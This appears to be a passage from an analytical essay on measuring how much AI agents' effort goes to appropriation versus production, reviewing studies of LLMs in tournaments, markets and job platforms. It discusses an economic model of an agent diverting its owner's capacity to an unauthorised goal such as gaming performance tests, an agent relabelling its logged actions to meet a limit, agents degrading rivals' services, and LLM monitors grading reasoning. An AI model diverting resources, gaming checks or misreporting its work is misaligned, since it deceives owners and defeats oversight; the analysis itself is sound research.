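In a Colonel Blotto game, two players divide fixed budgets among several battlefields, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) presented the game as a presidential election. Each candidate has 100 campaign trips to distribute among nine states, and the candidate who wins more states wins the match. Every entry in a tournament played every other entry once.

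The first tournament had 205 valid entries, all from people. The winning entry sent 21 trips to each of two states, 17 to a third and 13 to each of two more, and divided the remaining 15 among the other four. It won about 81% of its matches, and it beats an even split of 11 or 12 trips per state by five states to four.

The same allocation also won the second tournament, in which about 200 people competed against a few popular language models that entered one strategy each. People took all of the top ten places, but this is weak evidence by itself because there were so few models. The third tournament therefore had as many strategies from models as from people. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people did better overall because they more often used well-judged rules of thumb, while the models' allocations were simpler and more alike. Entries closed in November 2025, so newer models might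 do better.

The tournament can't measure how willing candidates are to fight, regardless of who plays better. Candidates may make fewer than 100 trips, but an unused trip is worth nothing, so they have no reason to hold back. If we count every trip as appropriation, S is 100% for a candidate that uses its whole budget, even if it would much rather have spent the time on something else.

A small change to the rules would make spending informative. Suppose each state won is worth ten unused trips, and candidates keep the value of the trips they don't use. The game then becomes nine separate all-pay auctions, each for a prize of 10. In equilibrium, a candidate spends an average of 5 trips per state, or 45 in total, and keeps 55. S is 45%, and an agent that regularly used 70 trips would spend more than the prizes justify.

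### Haggling until the time runs out

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated an experiment that Vernon Smith published in 1962, with language models in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each trade at most one unit per round. Each is given only its own limit, the most it can pay or the least it can accept, and the limits run from $0.75 to $3.25. Traders post offers in random order for up to 300 turns, and a trade happens when one of them accepts the best offer from the other side. If the market works perfectly, six units are traded at about $2.00, and buyers and sellers gain $7.50 in total.

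Smith's subjects came close to that price within five rounds, but the models did less well. The table lists the range over five rounds, averaged over ten runs, and the spread of prices around $2.00 in the last round. Efficiency is the share of the possible gain that the traders achieved.

| Traders | Trades per round | Efficiency | Spread of prices in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5–6.2 | 79–91% | 11.7% |
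| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3–5.4 | 58–83% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2–3.8 | 36–67% | 15.6% |
| People (Smith) | 5–7 | not reported | 3.5% |

In its worst round, GPT-5.4 achieved $2.70 of the possible $7.50. The agents usually improved on the best offer by a single cent. Those running on GPT-5.4 mostly refused offers until the gap between buyers and sellers had almost closed, and the round often ended first. A buyer who can pay $3.25 and a seller who can accept $0.75 have $2.50 to share. Each cent one holds out for comes from the other, and if they run out of turns, they lose the whole $2.50.

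Struski and colleagues call this behaviour "aggressive rent-seeking", but posting an offer was free, so the agents spent no resources on taking. Surplus was lost because trades didn't happen or went to the wrong traders. D and S are therefore both zero, even though up to 64% of the market's possible gains were lost. By Clifton's test, however, a missed trade is a costly conflict, because both traders would have preferred to make it. The traders' private information about their limits is one of his standard causes of such conflict.

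The experiment could reveal appropriation if each turn used computing time that the agents could have spent on productive work. Someone would still have to classify the offers. Raising a bid by one cent is a way of holding out for a better price, but it also brings the two sides closer to a trade.

Part of the loss may come from the limit of 300 turns. Struski and colleagues accept that GPT-5.4 might have made more trades with more time, though they regard slowness as a real defect in a market. They also warn against treating every high price among such agents as collusion, because the agents may simply fail to reach the competitive price. This warning applies less to the Cournot experiment, in which the agents started at the equilibrium and then moved to the quantities that maximised their joint profit.

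### A job market with free bids

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) presents *AI-Work*, a simulated freelance platform where agents compete to be hired. In every round, each agent chooses between bidding for jobs and training to improve a skill. The platform ranks bids by price and reputation, with some random variation. With the standard settings, an agent improves its score as much by halving its price as by raising its reputation 59%. Agents see who won earlier jobs and how reputations changed.

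Eight language models from 2025 competed for 100 rounds. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B took the largest market share, 15%, by underbidding. Its winning bids averaged 55% of the client's budget, and it trained in only 3% of rounds. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B took nearly 13% of the market. Its winning bids averaged 87% of the budget, and it trained in 11% of rounds.

Chiu and colleagues then had the platform publish the previous round's winning prices. Agents undercut those prices, and winning bids late in the game fell from 71% of the client's budget to 61%. Like a seller's price cut, this drop is a transfer, so on a job with a $100 budget the client gains the $10 that the worker loses.

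Fierce bidding may cause a real loss if it leads agents to train less and do worse work. Chiu and colleagues found less training when prices were public, although the size of the effect depended on how the platform calculated reputations. Tying agents' pay to the quality of their work had a clearer effect, raising clients' average benefit from 0.31 to 0.66 on the study's scale.

An agent's rounds are scarce, but the share it spends bidding would overstate S. An agent that wins a job does the work in the same round, so the rounds counted as bidding include nearly all of the production. By this measure, GPT-OSS-120B would have an S of 97%, even though it won most of the jobs it bid for and carried them out.

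Training is also hard to classify as productive or appropriative. Under a flat fee, a better-trained agent earns no more for doing a given job well, and gains only because a higher reputation helps it win later jobs over competing agents. When pay depends on quality, training also raises what the agent earns from each job. The client gets better work in both cases, so the agent's reason for training doesn't reliably show whether the training is productive.

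### An agent with its own score

In all these experiments the agents compete for their own profit. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, instead models an agent that works for a firm but also pursues something the firm doesn't want. The firm gives the agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses part of it, a, for useful services and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task. Pinter's example is software development, where an agent may spend capacity on passing performance tests without making the software work.

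The agent's objective combines the firm's expected profit with a score from the unauthorised task, and this score rises with b at a diminishing rate. The firm's owner knows about the score but can't change the agent's reward or directly control how it uses the capacity. The owner hires workers after the agent has chosen, and wages adjust until everyone who wants to work has a job.

Diversion also endangers everyone else, because an event that destroys part of total output becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity. Pinter cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a case in which AI agents' unauthorised actions harmed another firm. Each firm in the model is too small for any one agent's choice to noticeably change this shared risk, so agents don't take their own effect on it into account.

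Write κ for the share of income that people expect to keep after allowing for the possible loss. Pinter illustrates the model with one unit of capacity, for which the agent's best choice satisfies

κ · 0.2 · a^(−0.8) = 0.023 / (0.1 + b).

The left side is what another unit of useful work adds to the firm's expected profit, and the right side is what another unit of diversion adds to the score.

### When prices hold the agent back, and when they don't

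If agents everywhere divert more capacity from useful work, firms have fewer useful AI services, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining AI services more profitable. If useful capacity halves, an extra unit of it becomes 59% more valuable at the old wage, and 74% more valuable once wages have fallen. Because each agent cares about profit as well as its score, this higher value gives it a reason to return to useful work. Pinter calls this effect price discipline and shows that if the common risk were fixed, there would be only one equilibrium.

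But the risk rises with diversion. In the illustration, the event destroys 99% of output and

κ = 0.01 + 0.99 · exp(−5b).

The common loss reduces profit but not the agent's score, so an agent that has passed its test keeps the credit even if the economy later collapses. When agents expect a high risk, useful work brings them little and they divert more, which produces the high risk they expected. With these numbers the model has three equilibria. Pinter gives the amounts diverted, and the other columns follow from the formulas.

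| Capacity diverted | Chance of the common loss | Output before any loss | Expected consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 35% | 83% | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 87% | 99% | 0.66 | 0.015 |

Output would be 1 if the agents diverted nothing. Price discipline is working as it should in the last row, where useful capacity is so scarce that an extra unit is worth about five times as much as in the first row, before allowing for the loss. But people expect to keep only about 2% of income, compared with 86% in the first row, so useful work adds only about an eighth as much to the agent's objective. The middle equilibrium is unstable because a small error in expectations would grow until the economy reached one of the other two.

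The result depends on the assumption that the loss would reduce the score by a smaller proportion than profit. If both fell in the same proportion, expecting a disaster would no longer make diversion more attractive, though diversion could still cause one. The agent must also care about profit, since prices do not influence an agent that cares only about its score.

More checking doesn't always solve the problem. If all firms spend more on verifying what their agents do, useful services increase, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which partly offsets the benefit. Pinter finds that moving some spending from AI capacity to verification can make people better off. Firms may also install too much capacity, because each ignores how its investment affects wages and the common risk. With two industries, though, more AI in one can make the other's product scarce and expensive, which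 draws agents there back to useful work.

These results are theoretical, and Pinter chose the numbers above to show that several equilibria are possible. Pinter then asked leading language models to estimate more plausible values, and their central estimates implied a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory, and language models' estimates of how AI agents behave can't replace observations of those agents.

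Diversion only partly fits the earlier definition of appropriation. The agent uses its owner's capacity for its own purposes, much as an employee might use the firm's time, but the owner isn't spending effort in a contest against it. If we count diversion as appropriation, S is 3% in the best equilibrium, where people expect to lose about 14% of what they could have consumed.

### An invented log of 100 units

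None of these studies recorded how agents divide their effort between making and taking when free to do either. The following log is invented to show how that division could be calculated. An agent runs a small online service for its owner and uses 100 units of computing time in a month.

| Activity | Units |
|---|---|
| Improving the product | 60 |
| Pitching to possible customers | 15 |
| Defending its own servers | 10 |
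| Degrading rivals' services | 15 |

The same behaviour by the agent gives different values of S depending on what counts as appropriation. S is 15% if only attacks on rivals count, 25% if defence also counts, as it does for Garfinkel and Skaperdas, and 40% if pitching is included too because it draws customers away from rivals.

Knowing what customers would have done without the pitches would settle some of the disagreement. Suppose the pitches brought in ten customers, of whom six left a rival with an equally good product and four would otherwise have bought nothing. We could then count six-tenths of the pitching, or 9 units, which gives an S of 34% with defence included. But the log doesn't record what customers would otherwise have done, so the owner might have to stop pitching to a random group of potential customers and compare the results.

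Other entries serve several purposes that no information available at the time could separate. Suppose 8 of the 60 product units went into a tool that searches software for security flaws. The agent can use it to repair its own service, which makes the product better and safer, or to break into a rival's. If it does the first this month and the second next month, the same 8 units belong in three rows of the table. Counting them as attack raises the narrowest measure from 15% to 23%. Waiting to see how the agent uses the tool would be more accurate, but any warning would then come after the break-in, when it is of little use.

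### Who classifies the actions

The agent could label its own actions, since it knows more about them than anyone else. But if its owner rewards it for a low S, it can lower S by changing the labels without changing what it does. Suppose the owner limits S to 20%, counting defence, and the agent is at 25%. It could meet the limit by recording 5 units of server defence as product maintenance, and an engineer might well agree with the new label.

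The owner has a similar interest if customers or regulators will see the figure, while a rival would prefer to call the pitching unfair and the security tool a weapon. An outside auditor has less reason to favour either side, but needs both firms' records to tell whether a burst of traffic to the rival's website was an attack or a routine price comparison.

A second language model could do the sorting, which may be the only practical way to review millions of actions. Chiu and colleagues used one to grade their agents' written reasoning on planning, self-assessment and awareness of competitors. Its overall grades correlated at 0.79 with those of human graders. That is encouraging, but the task had a clear grading guide and the agents had no reason to disguise anything. People would still have to decide, before the grading began, whether the guide should count defence or pitching.

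Written reasoning is also uncertain evidence of purpose. Struski and colleagues found that Gemini's reasoning shifted from strategic language to language of urgency when it was about to accept an offer, but they caution that such text may not reflect the process that produced the decision. Even an accurate account of an agent's purpose can be a poor guide to the effects of its actions. The Cournot agent raised its output to punish a rival, but this also lowered the price for buyers.
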